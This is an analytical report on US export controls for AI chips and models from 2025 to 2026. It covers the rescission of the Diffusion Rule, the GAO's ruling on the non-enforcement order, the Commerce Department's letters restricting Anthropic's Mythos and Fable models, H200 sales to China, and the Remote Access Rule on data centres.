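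The Huawei export plans that became public in 2025 were small. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but her office then withdrew the announcement. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei was offering an older chip to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, in quantities of a few thousand, and had not completed a sale. A few thousand of these chips would provide roughly as much computing power as the rule would have let a single company import from the United States each year without a licence.

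Buyers had their own reasons for caution. Swissinfo notes that Switzerland would have few options if American supplies stopped, because no other country came close to producing the latest generation of chips. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export law. That warning came with the announcement that the Diffusion Rule would be withdrawn, so it may have deterred sales.

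The comparison with 5G fails because the supply conditions were different. Huawei could offer mobile operators good 5G equipment at a low price in whatever quantity they wanted, and no large American company made a rival product. In AI chips, an American company had the better product, and Huawei could not meet demand even in China.

### The Gulf deals after the withdrawal

Once the caps were gone, large buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates made deals with American technology companies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes a wave of such agreements across the Gulf in mid-2025, around the time of Trump's visit there. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, spoke of 600,000 chips over three years, and the Emirati company G42 had sought 100,000 a year.

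Chinese suppliers could not have filled orders of this size. The table shows how many 910Cs would provide the same computing power, assuming the Gulf companies wanted Nvidia B200s at about 36,000 TPP each.

| | Billion TPP | Equivalent in 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| One country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 | 0.79 | 63,000 |
| G42's request, per year | 3.6 | 288,000 |
| Humain's announced plan, average per year | 7.2 | 576,000 |
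| Huawei's output in 2025, by Kessler's estimate | 2.5 | 200,000 |
| Huawei's plan for 910Cs in 2026 | 7.5 | 600,000 |

G42 alone would have needed more chips in a year than Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Humain would have needed nearly all the 910Cs that Huawei hoped to make in 2026.

The American chips came slowly too. Both countries had needed licences since October 2023, under a rule that the withdrawal did not affect. According to Just Security, Commerce did not approve major exports until November 2025, when it authorised 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The electricity figure implies that each company was to get 35,000. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size.

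This was less than the Diffusion Rule might have allowed. If the 35,000 processors were GB300s, they amounted to 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than a doubled country allocation, but a company with national validated end user status could have installed them all by the second quarter of 2026. G42 might well have failed the vetting, given its reported ties to Huawei. Still, the caps did not limit deliveries in the first year after the announced withdrawal. Just Security attributes the limited deliveries to disagreements within the US government about security, and reports that Commerce held up the sales to press the Emirates on their investment promises.

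During the delay, Emirati leaders grew frustrated with Washington, but neither country is known to have replaced its American orders with Chinese ones. This suggests that buyers don't switch suppliers quickly, but the evidence is not strong because both governments had reason to think the chips would eventually arrive. A buyer facing a fixed cap until 2027 might have switched sooner.

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into export-control group A:5, alongside America's traditional allies. Just Security says this gave G42 nearly unrestricted access to American chips and removed the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, apparently without new Emirati security commitments in return. Demand may be lower than the 2025 announcements suggested. Iranian attacks on data centres had raised the cost of building in the region, and Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the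 Emirates had been offline since March.

European governments also continued to choose American suppliers. In an August 2025 joint statement, the EU said it would buy $40 billion of AI chips from the United States and adopt American security standards to prevent technology leaks, according to Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. This was a political pledge, not an order, but its terms were roughly those the Diffusion Rule had offered second-tier governments, without the ranking that had offended them.

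Glueck also made a longer-term argument, which these figures do not refute. He conceded that Chinese technology "may be inferior for now", but worried that frustrated customers would pay Chinese manufacturers to improve it, so that Beijing would no longer have to subsidise them. Nobody can test this directly, because the caps never took effect. It would have mattered most after 2027, when Huawei might have had chips to spare. BIS planned to review the allocations every year and could have raised them if Chinese exports began to grow. But by then some customers might already have built data centres and written software for Huawei's chips, and a higher cap would not easily have won them back.

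## The withdrawal of the rule, May 2025 to November 2026

The Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with it. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025), said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and promised a replacement "in the future", without giving a date or an outline.

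These reasons closely follow the complaints of chip companies and the governments of second-tier countries, and Commerce gave no figures to support them. The European Commission was pleased with the withdrawal. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier argues in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* that EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits.

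### Two versions of the announcement

The press release exists as a PDF dated 12 May and a web page dated 13 May. GAO compared the two and found that Commerce described the rescission as "initiated" in the PDF and "announced" on the web page.

Early reports point to two more changes to the web page. Law firms, including Reed Smith in *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), expected BIS to formalise the rescission in a Federal Register notice, but on the web page BIS promises a regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Commerce had issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. On the web page, BIS only alerts industry to "the risks" of using Chinese AI chips, including specific Ascend models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025)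 mentions an updated press release on 16 May, so BIS probably revised the web page within a few days and kept the original date.

The Huawei change mattered most to companies abroad. Under the stronger wording, a Malaysian data centre that had never bought an American product would have broken US law by switching on an Ascend chip. The softer wording allowed for cases in which no violation had occurred. The choice between "initiated" and "announced" mattered later, when GAO asked Commerce what it had done and Commerce relied on having only initiated a rescission.

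### Wide sales to partners, controls aimed at China

Kessler described the new policy as a "bold, inclusive strategy" for American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries", while keeping the technology from adversaries. In the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned regulations, BIS proposes a "more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of American AI technology abroad (entry reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

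The argument for a narrower policy is that the danger lies in China and other adversaries getting advanced chips, and most buyers in Poland or India pose little risk of this. Every sale to those buyers also spreads American technology and pays for more of it. A worldwide licence requirement therefore falls mostly on harmless transactions and offends friendly governments. On this view, BIS should keep the controls on Chinese buyers and act against the people who help them. The compliance-data company Kharon and the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, in *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), both read the May announcements as a move in this direction.

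The weak point is smuggling through friendly countries, because BIS learns about a suspicious order from a buyer who needs no licence only if the seller reports it. The administration seems to have partly accepted this, since it imposed licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026.

In practice, the policy also differed from Kessler's description. Some partners were still subject to licensing, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which exporters needed a licence before November 2026. The administration tightened some controls on China, but in January 2026 BIS eased its review of licence applications for certain chips going there.

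Kessler's order covered model weights too. Nextgov noted that the administration's new chip measures included nothing to replace that part of the Biden rule. A developer could again send the weights of its best closed model abroad without worrying about ECCN 4E091. BIS took no public step to fill this gap until it wrote to AI companies in June 2026.

### The three guidance documents

BIS issued three guidance documents with the press release to explain how it interpreted existing licence requirements and what it expected a careful exporter to check. Guidance cannot create a licence requirement.

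One document dealt with Chinese AI chips and General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. Under this provision, someone who knows that a violation of the EAR has occurred or is about to occur in connection with an item may not buy, use, store or service it, or deal with it in almost any other way. The provision can apply to a Huawei chip because of the foreign direct product rule. If a manufacturer used American equipment to make the chip without a licence that US law required, it broke the law, and a later buyer who knew this could be breaking the law too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists possible penalties including imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges.

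BIS also published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. According to Reed Smith, the statement relied on part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports for particular uses. The law firm Freshfields says BIS warned that training models for companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter needed a licence if it knew the training would support either, but probably didn't need one to rent out chips in Malaysia so that a Chinese retailer could train a shopping assistant.

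For that reason, National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* argues that the withdrawal reopened a loophole for rented computing. "Reopened" overstates the change, because Commerce withdrew red flag 28, the rule's main safeguard against that loophole, before anyone had to comply with it.

The remaining document advised companies on how to avoid supplying smugglers. Kharon concludes that companies would have to screen buyers for hidden Chinese ownership and verify what customers told them about the final user. According to National Law Review (2026), the May guidance advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. At the ratio of chips to power in the Gulf licences, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 3,500 Blackwell processors. A smuggler who spread the same number of chips across several smaller sites would have attracted less attention.

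### A regulation that nobody enforced

According to GAO, the Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, although companies did not have to comply until 15 May. BIS had therefore already amended the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, by the time of the announcement, and a press release could not reverse the amendment. Commerce accepted this and told GAO that the framework would stay in the code until BIS had finished making a new rule.

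In April 2026, section 742.6 of the EAR still contained a licence requirement for chips going anywhere in the world and another for model weights. GAO's lawyers cited both that month.

BIS probably could have rescinded the rule in the summer of 2025, since the interim final rule it eventually used to do so took effect on the day of publication. It more likely delayed because officials could not agree on what should replace the rule.

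BIS did try to rescind parts of the rule. The Federal Register (2025) entry for the Diffusion Rule links to a planned action called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but according to its description in the Unified Agenda, BIS intended to rescind only "portions" of the changes. Chemical Facility Security News reports that on 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, and withdrew it on 13 March.

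Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on Reuters, describes the draft. It graded exports by the size of the installation:

- Shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s would get faster approval.
- For medium-sized installations, exporters would need clearance from Commerce before they could apply for a licence. The buyer would have to disclose its business activities and let American officials inspect the site.
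- If one organisation wanted 200,000 or more GB300s in a single country, its government would have to give the United States security assurances and the operator would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

This would have kept much of the structure that Commerce had condemned, but with more generous thresholds. A thousand GB300s come to about 60 million TPP, more than twice what a company could have imported in a year under the Low Processing Performance exception. The top threshold of 200,000 GB300s comes to 12 billion TPP, more than twice the 2027 cap for a company with national validated end user status.

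Tom's Hardware estimates that the investment condition could have doubled buyers' costs if Commerce had copied the terms of the Gulf licences, which reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for each dollar spent at home. Those terms would have doubled the capital buyers had to raise, but their costs would have less than doubled because they would own the US investments and could earn money from them. An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft, although BIS had submitted it as a final rule.

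### The GAO decision of 12 May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the head of GAO on 19 November 2025 to ask whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Under this 1996 law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. If the disapproval becomes law, the rule has no force and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form". BIS had not sent the press release to Congress.

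GAO asked Commerce for its legal views in December, received them on 30 January 2026 and issued its decision on 12 May. It treated the planned rescission separately from the order not to enforce the rule.

GAO agreed with Commerce that the rescission was not yet a final action for Congress to review. The department had announced the start of a rulemaking process but had not completed the steps for repealing a regulation.

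The order not to enforce was another matter. The Congressional Review Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements or prescribes law or policy, or describes the agency's own organisation or procedures. GAO went through the elements:

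1. Commerce is an agency, and it had acted on its own statutory authority, not merely passed on a decision by the President.
2. The order applied to everyone whom the Diffusion Rule regulated, and it concerned what BIS would do from then on.
3. It changed policy, because BIS would no longer enforce this rule against anyone.

Commerce replied that the order was not a final agency action. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 appeals court case, under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that the court was deciding when a private party may sue, not when Congress may review a rule. It also thought the order was final in any ordinary sense. In 2024 GAO had found that draft guidance from another part of Commerce was not a rule, because the agency had asked for comments and meant to revise the text. Kessler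 had not asked for comments on his order, and Commerce could not name any further step that might alter it.

Commerce also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The Act exempts rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO had applied this exemption in 2018 to a Justice Department memo on prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, because the memo did not change the crime or the penalties. It found that Commerce had gone further by suspending licensing and reporting requirements for a whole industry and behaving as though the Diffusion Rule no longer existed. GAO thought this was closer to the case of a credit union regulator that had used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement. Commerce had also weakened its argument by writing that non-enforcement would have a "significant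 positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

An earlier GAO decision on student loans is harder to distinguish. The Education Department had announced that for 12 months it would not treat borrowers who missed payments as in default. GAO exempted that policy because the payments remained due. The obligations in the Diffusion Rule also remained, as GAO itself insisted. But interest on the loans kept accruing and the leniency had an end date, whereas Commerce had set no date after which exporters would have to comply. These differences seem enough to justify the result, though a court might have disagreed.

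GAO advises Congress and could not order BIS to enforce the rule. Warren put the full text of the decision into the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. By Senate custom, this step can open the period for a disapproval vote on a rule that an agency never submitted to Congress. A disapproval resolution would have cancelled Kessler's order only if President Trump signed it or two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

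### What exporters had to work out

After the decision, Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because it was still the law and the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act.

Suppose an American supplier shipped 3,000 H100s to a Polish hospital group in June 2025. The order was too large for the Low Processing Performance exception, so the regulation required a licence, but the supplier presumably never applied for one because the press release indicated that it didn't need to. BIS could bring a case until June 2030, during the next president's term. A company that later services the servers, knowing how they got to Poland, might also violate General Prohibition 10.

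The supplier would have a good defence. As Pillsbury points out, companies could argue that they had relied on the department's own announcement, and a judge seems unlikely to punish them for relying on what the head of BIS said. The risk was probably small, but it was still strange for the government to ask companies to accept it while urging them to sell more chips abroad.

Some companies wondered whether BIS's non-enforcement order had also suspended the 2023 licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the stronger chips, from section 744.23 to section 742.6. That put it within the text that BIS had told its officials not to enforce.

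BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release and 19 days after the GAO decision, that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and had applied all along. It added that, until further notice, genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of this guidance. BIS presumably suspected that some of them had bought chips believing the requirement did not apply. The policy was meant to concentrate on China, so a year of doubt about the main control on Chinese subsidiaries was a serious lapse.

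### Formal rescission

BIS announced its next rule on 15 November 2026 and published it four days later as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Most of it concerns new controls on chips and rented computing. At the end of the summary, BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, saying that it "has never been enforced".

In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes export rules itself, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue this one.

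Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists what BIS deleted:

- the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the computers that contain them
- ECCN 4E091, the entry for the weights of advanced closed models
- section 734.9(l), which extended US law to weights that foreign developers produced with American-controlled chips
- Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the exception for companies from first-tier countries
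- Low Processing Performance, the exception for small orders
- the data center validated end user authorization, including the national and universal versions

BIS also removed the country tiers, as the law firm Katten confirms in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier requirements for particular country groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and added the five new countries.

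The deletions went further than restoring the position of early January 2025, because they also removed the validated end user programme for data centres, which predated the Diffusion Rule. Buyers such as Saudi universities, in countries that the 2023 controls covered, also lost the small-order exception, which in theory had spared them from needing a licence.

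## Separate controls on models and on computing in 2026

After BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, US export law had no general control on model weights. Commerce had tried another way of controlling models that June, by writing to a single developer about two of its products. It regulated computing separately, through a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China and the Remote Access Rule in November.

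### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to notify an individual company that it needs a licence for specified items or customers. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

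According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer in-country its Mythos and Fable models, or to give them to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes it as a limited version of Mythos 5, a more advanced model available to few customers. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

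Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreign users on such short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the licence requirement did not cover.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the fault was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, presented the order as a last resort after the company refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the fault narrow and its consequences minor. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. That is hard to explain if the technology itself was gravely dangerous, unless officials expected other developers to cooperate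 without an order.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the requirement in a second letter. Lutnick found that safeguards were sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the less powerful version meant for the public, so Mythos 5 came back first, for a few users, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

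On 1 July, MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the controls on both models had ended. Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back gradually and said it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organisations.

### Access to a running model

The Diffusion Rule had not restricted foreigners' online use of models, and it had let developers' permanent foreign employees work with the weights. The June letter stopped both for the two models it named. It set no compute threshold and did not apply to other companies' models, however capable.

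Mayer Brown lists two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

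Both grounds assume that using a model over the internet counts as an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside the regulations if the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, so it evidently thought a new law was needed. The bill had not become law by November.

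Calling a model "technology" is also a problem, because in export law the word means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile part is an example. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify any item that Mythos or Fable is needed for. The military intelligence provision also covers only particular countries, whereas the letter required a licence for Canadians as well as Russians. The law firm accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

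Rozenshtein, writing before the legal grounds were public, thought the order was at least plausible in law. He considered three things that it might control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people needed to fix the fault.
- **Dangerous answers.** If a model's answer would help someone build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, the answer itself might be controlled technology. This would justify making Anthropic filter its answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign users only if the filters did not work.
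- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, and has the least support in earlier practice.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case more sympathetically. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and an advanced model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to govern. That is a good argument for controlling weights, but it does less to explain why answering a question on an American server counts as exporting the model, since the user receives the answer but not the weights needed to produce another.

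Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the US government. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Access was restored a week after the suit became public, so a court may never have to decide the case.

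With a letter, Commerce could act within days of learning about a particular weakness, while ECCN 4E091 would have covered models above a fixed threshold of training compute, whether or not anyone had found them dangerous. But other developers could not tell from the letter what would lead Commerce to send them one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, and publish the technical characteristics that concern it. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. He wanted outside experts to assess the danger first, and he wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

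The episode also showed customers abroad that Washington could switch off a model they relied on. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that their governments may turn to Chinese AI. Chip companies made the same prediction about the Diffusion Rule, but Huawei had too few chips to replace American ones. Chinese open-weight models have no such shortage because anyone can download a copy, although running it still requires chips. The warning is therefore more plausible for models than it was for chips.

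### H200 sales to China

BIS had loosened the chip controls on China five months before the letter to Anthropic. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed applications to export the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau case by case. Before that, its default was to refuse them.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, or reading speed, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has about 40% more memory bandwidth. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, well over the limit.

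The exporter has to certify several things. As BIS sets them out, the main ones are:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and factories will not divert capacity from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
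- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The applicant must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent companies are.

The 50% limit can allow very large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to send 500,000 to China, with a total of about 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have let India import on ordinary licences over three years, and slightly more than Huawei hoped to produce in 2026. BIS can still refuse any application. It expected about 100 more applications a year but did not say how many it would approve.

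Because of the testing requirement, chips from Taiwanese factories have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits. The government could presumably collect the tariff when the chips arrived for testing, which would give it a financial interest in sales that its security policy had previously discouraged.

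The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its subsidiary in Singapore, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. BIS does not explain in the preamble why it treats the subsidiary more strictly than a user in China.

### Rented computing and the 12 million TPP threshold

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to a sudden rise in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres served customers in China. The Remote Access Rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is mainly a response to these rentals.

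Its central provision is new section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a combined total of more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. BIS decides on licences case by case.

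The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s (National Law Review gives 758 as the number that exceeds it), or 334 B200s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Training a model on the scale that the Diffusion Rule covered would therefore take too long to be practical for a Chinese developer that stays below the threshold. The developer could still do a good deal of smaller-scale training and run existing models.

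BIS anticipated that operators would divide the work among several sites, so it counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The links can be digital, so putting the servers in separate buildings is not enough to stay below the threshold. Two unrelated operators that each rent out 700 H100s to the same Chinese company would seem to fall below it, as long as their facilities do not work together. That would help a customer answering many separate questions more than one training a single large model, because training requires constant communication between chips.

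According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies the rule to access by a company outside the D:5 group if that company trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training or provides a D:5 company with models. For example, if a Japanese developer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a Chinese bank, anyone who knowingly supplies chips for this purpose needs a licence, even though the developer is not Chinese and the bank does not use the chips itself.

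One exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The data centre must provide computing power only for such systems, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman says the exception excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

National Law Review finds that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips that never leave the country have not been exported. A Chinese company can thus rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without being subject to the new section, though other restrictions on particular users and uses might apply. BIS may be less worried about those chips because American authorities can inspect the site. But the chips' location makes little difference to someone who wants to stop Chinese developers from training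 large models.

### Knowing the customer's customers

Section 744.24 depends on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS has added detailed expectations about what a seller should find out. A company selling servers to a Thai data centre must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

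If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This removes an incentive for sellers to ask few questions. It also makes them depend on information that their customers may consider confidential, and small data centres may not be sure who ultimately owns their clients.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes. For example, an operator that has served only Thai companies must apply for a licence if it then rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even if someone else imported the chips.

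BIS also narrowed the "de minimis" provisions of the EAR, which can exempt foreign products with a small share of American content from US jurisdiction. Companies can no longer use this exemption for controlled chips inside a foreign-made server if they know that someone will use the server in a way that section 744.24 restricts.

### The five added countries

Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. The government can add more countries. Holland & Knight notes that the United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, under which transactions involving only certain pre-approved organisations need no licence.

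If the cloud company that wanted 60,000 H100s in Malaysia were American, the destination would not now trigger a licence requirement, and there would be no limit on the number of chips. A Malaysian or Singaporean company would have to apply for a licence, but there would be no country allocation for other buyers to use up. Either company would need to monitor who rents its chips, because renting just 1.3% of them to Chinese companies would exceed the fixed threshold of 12 million TPP.

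The exemption for American companies makes sense if the main danger is smuggling, since BIS can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States. It also gives those companies an advantage over local competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained of a similar advantage under the Diffusion Rule's universal status. Unlike the new exemption, that status required vetting and limited how much of its computing power a company could put abroad.

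The Remote Access Rule also deals with Chinese-designed chips made in foreign factories. It gives a factory fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls when BIS has not approved the designer. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers in Israel, which is outside the country groups whose companies can qualify as "authorized".

### The dispute over BIS's authority

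BIS describes the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. This is a reasonable argument for new shipments, because export law has long let the government ask what a buyer will do with a product, and renting out a chip's computing power to a Chinese company is one possible use. BIS requires a licence for sending or transferring the chips, not for the rental itself.

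Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS has considerably narrowed, but not entirely overturned, its earlier advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale is more doubtful about the agency's authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. In court, it would have to explain why it now claims that it already had the power.

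The definition of a transfer helps BIS control chips that are already abroad. It includes a change of end use within a foreign country, so an operator that switches from Thai to Chinese customers may well have made a transfer. The definition is much harder to apply to an operator that keeps serving Chinese customers it had before the rule came out, because the end use has not changed and nobody has shipped anything. BIS says that data centres already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" here or identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

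The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and most companies took this to mean the buyer or owner. In the preamble to the Remote Access Rule, BIS says the phrase has always included a Chinese company that is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

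Under that reading, someone who in December 2023 knowingly supplied a Malaysian data centre built mainly for one Chinese tenant broke the law, and the government could bring a case until December 2028. National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centres contestable. They seem right to object. The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, but BIS had publicly advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and companies had built a large business in Southeast Asia on that advice. A supplier that reports such a shipment now might reduce its penalty but would also give BIS the evidence.

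### The Diffusion Rule and the 2026 measures compared

| Measure | What it controls | Where it applies | Threshold | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: chips | Shipments of advanced chips | Worldwide, with caps for second-tier countries | 790 million TPP per second-tier country over three years on ordinary licences | First-tier companies; 26.9 million TPP per corporate group a year; validated end users; manufacturing |
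| Diffusion Rule: weights | Copies of closed models' weights | Worldwide | 10^26 training operations, or more if open models advanced | Published weights; first-tier companies with secure storage |
| January 2026 rule | Review of H200-class chip exports | China and Macau | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s for case-by-case review | None; the exporter must meet the supply, testing and security conditions |
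| June 2026 letters | Foreign persons' access to Mythos and Fable | Worldwide, including inside the United States | None | Trusted partners for Mythos 5 from 26 June; controls lifted by 1 July |
| Remote Access Rule: data centres | Chips for data centres serving companies from Macau or D:5 countries | Any foreign country | More than 12 million TPP of access | Commercial recommender systems |
| Remote Access Rule: added countries | Shipments of advanced chips | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | No minimum quantity | Recipients with US headquarters or parent, if the supplier reports monthly |

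The 12 million TPP threshold applies to the total computing power that a data centre makes available to all its Chinese and other D:5 customers, and it does not renew. The 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule allowed without a licence was a yearly hardware allowance for one corporate group. WilmerHale compares the two figures and expects the lower one to affect more companies, but they measure different things.

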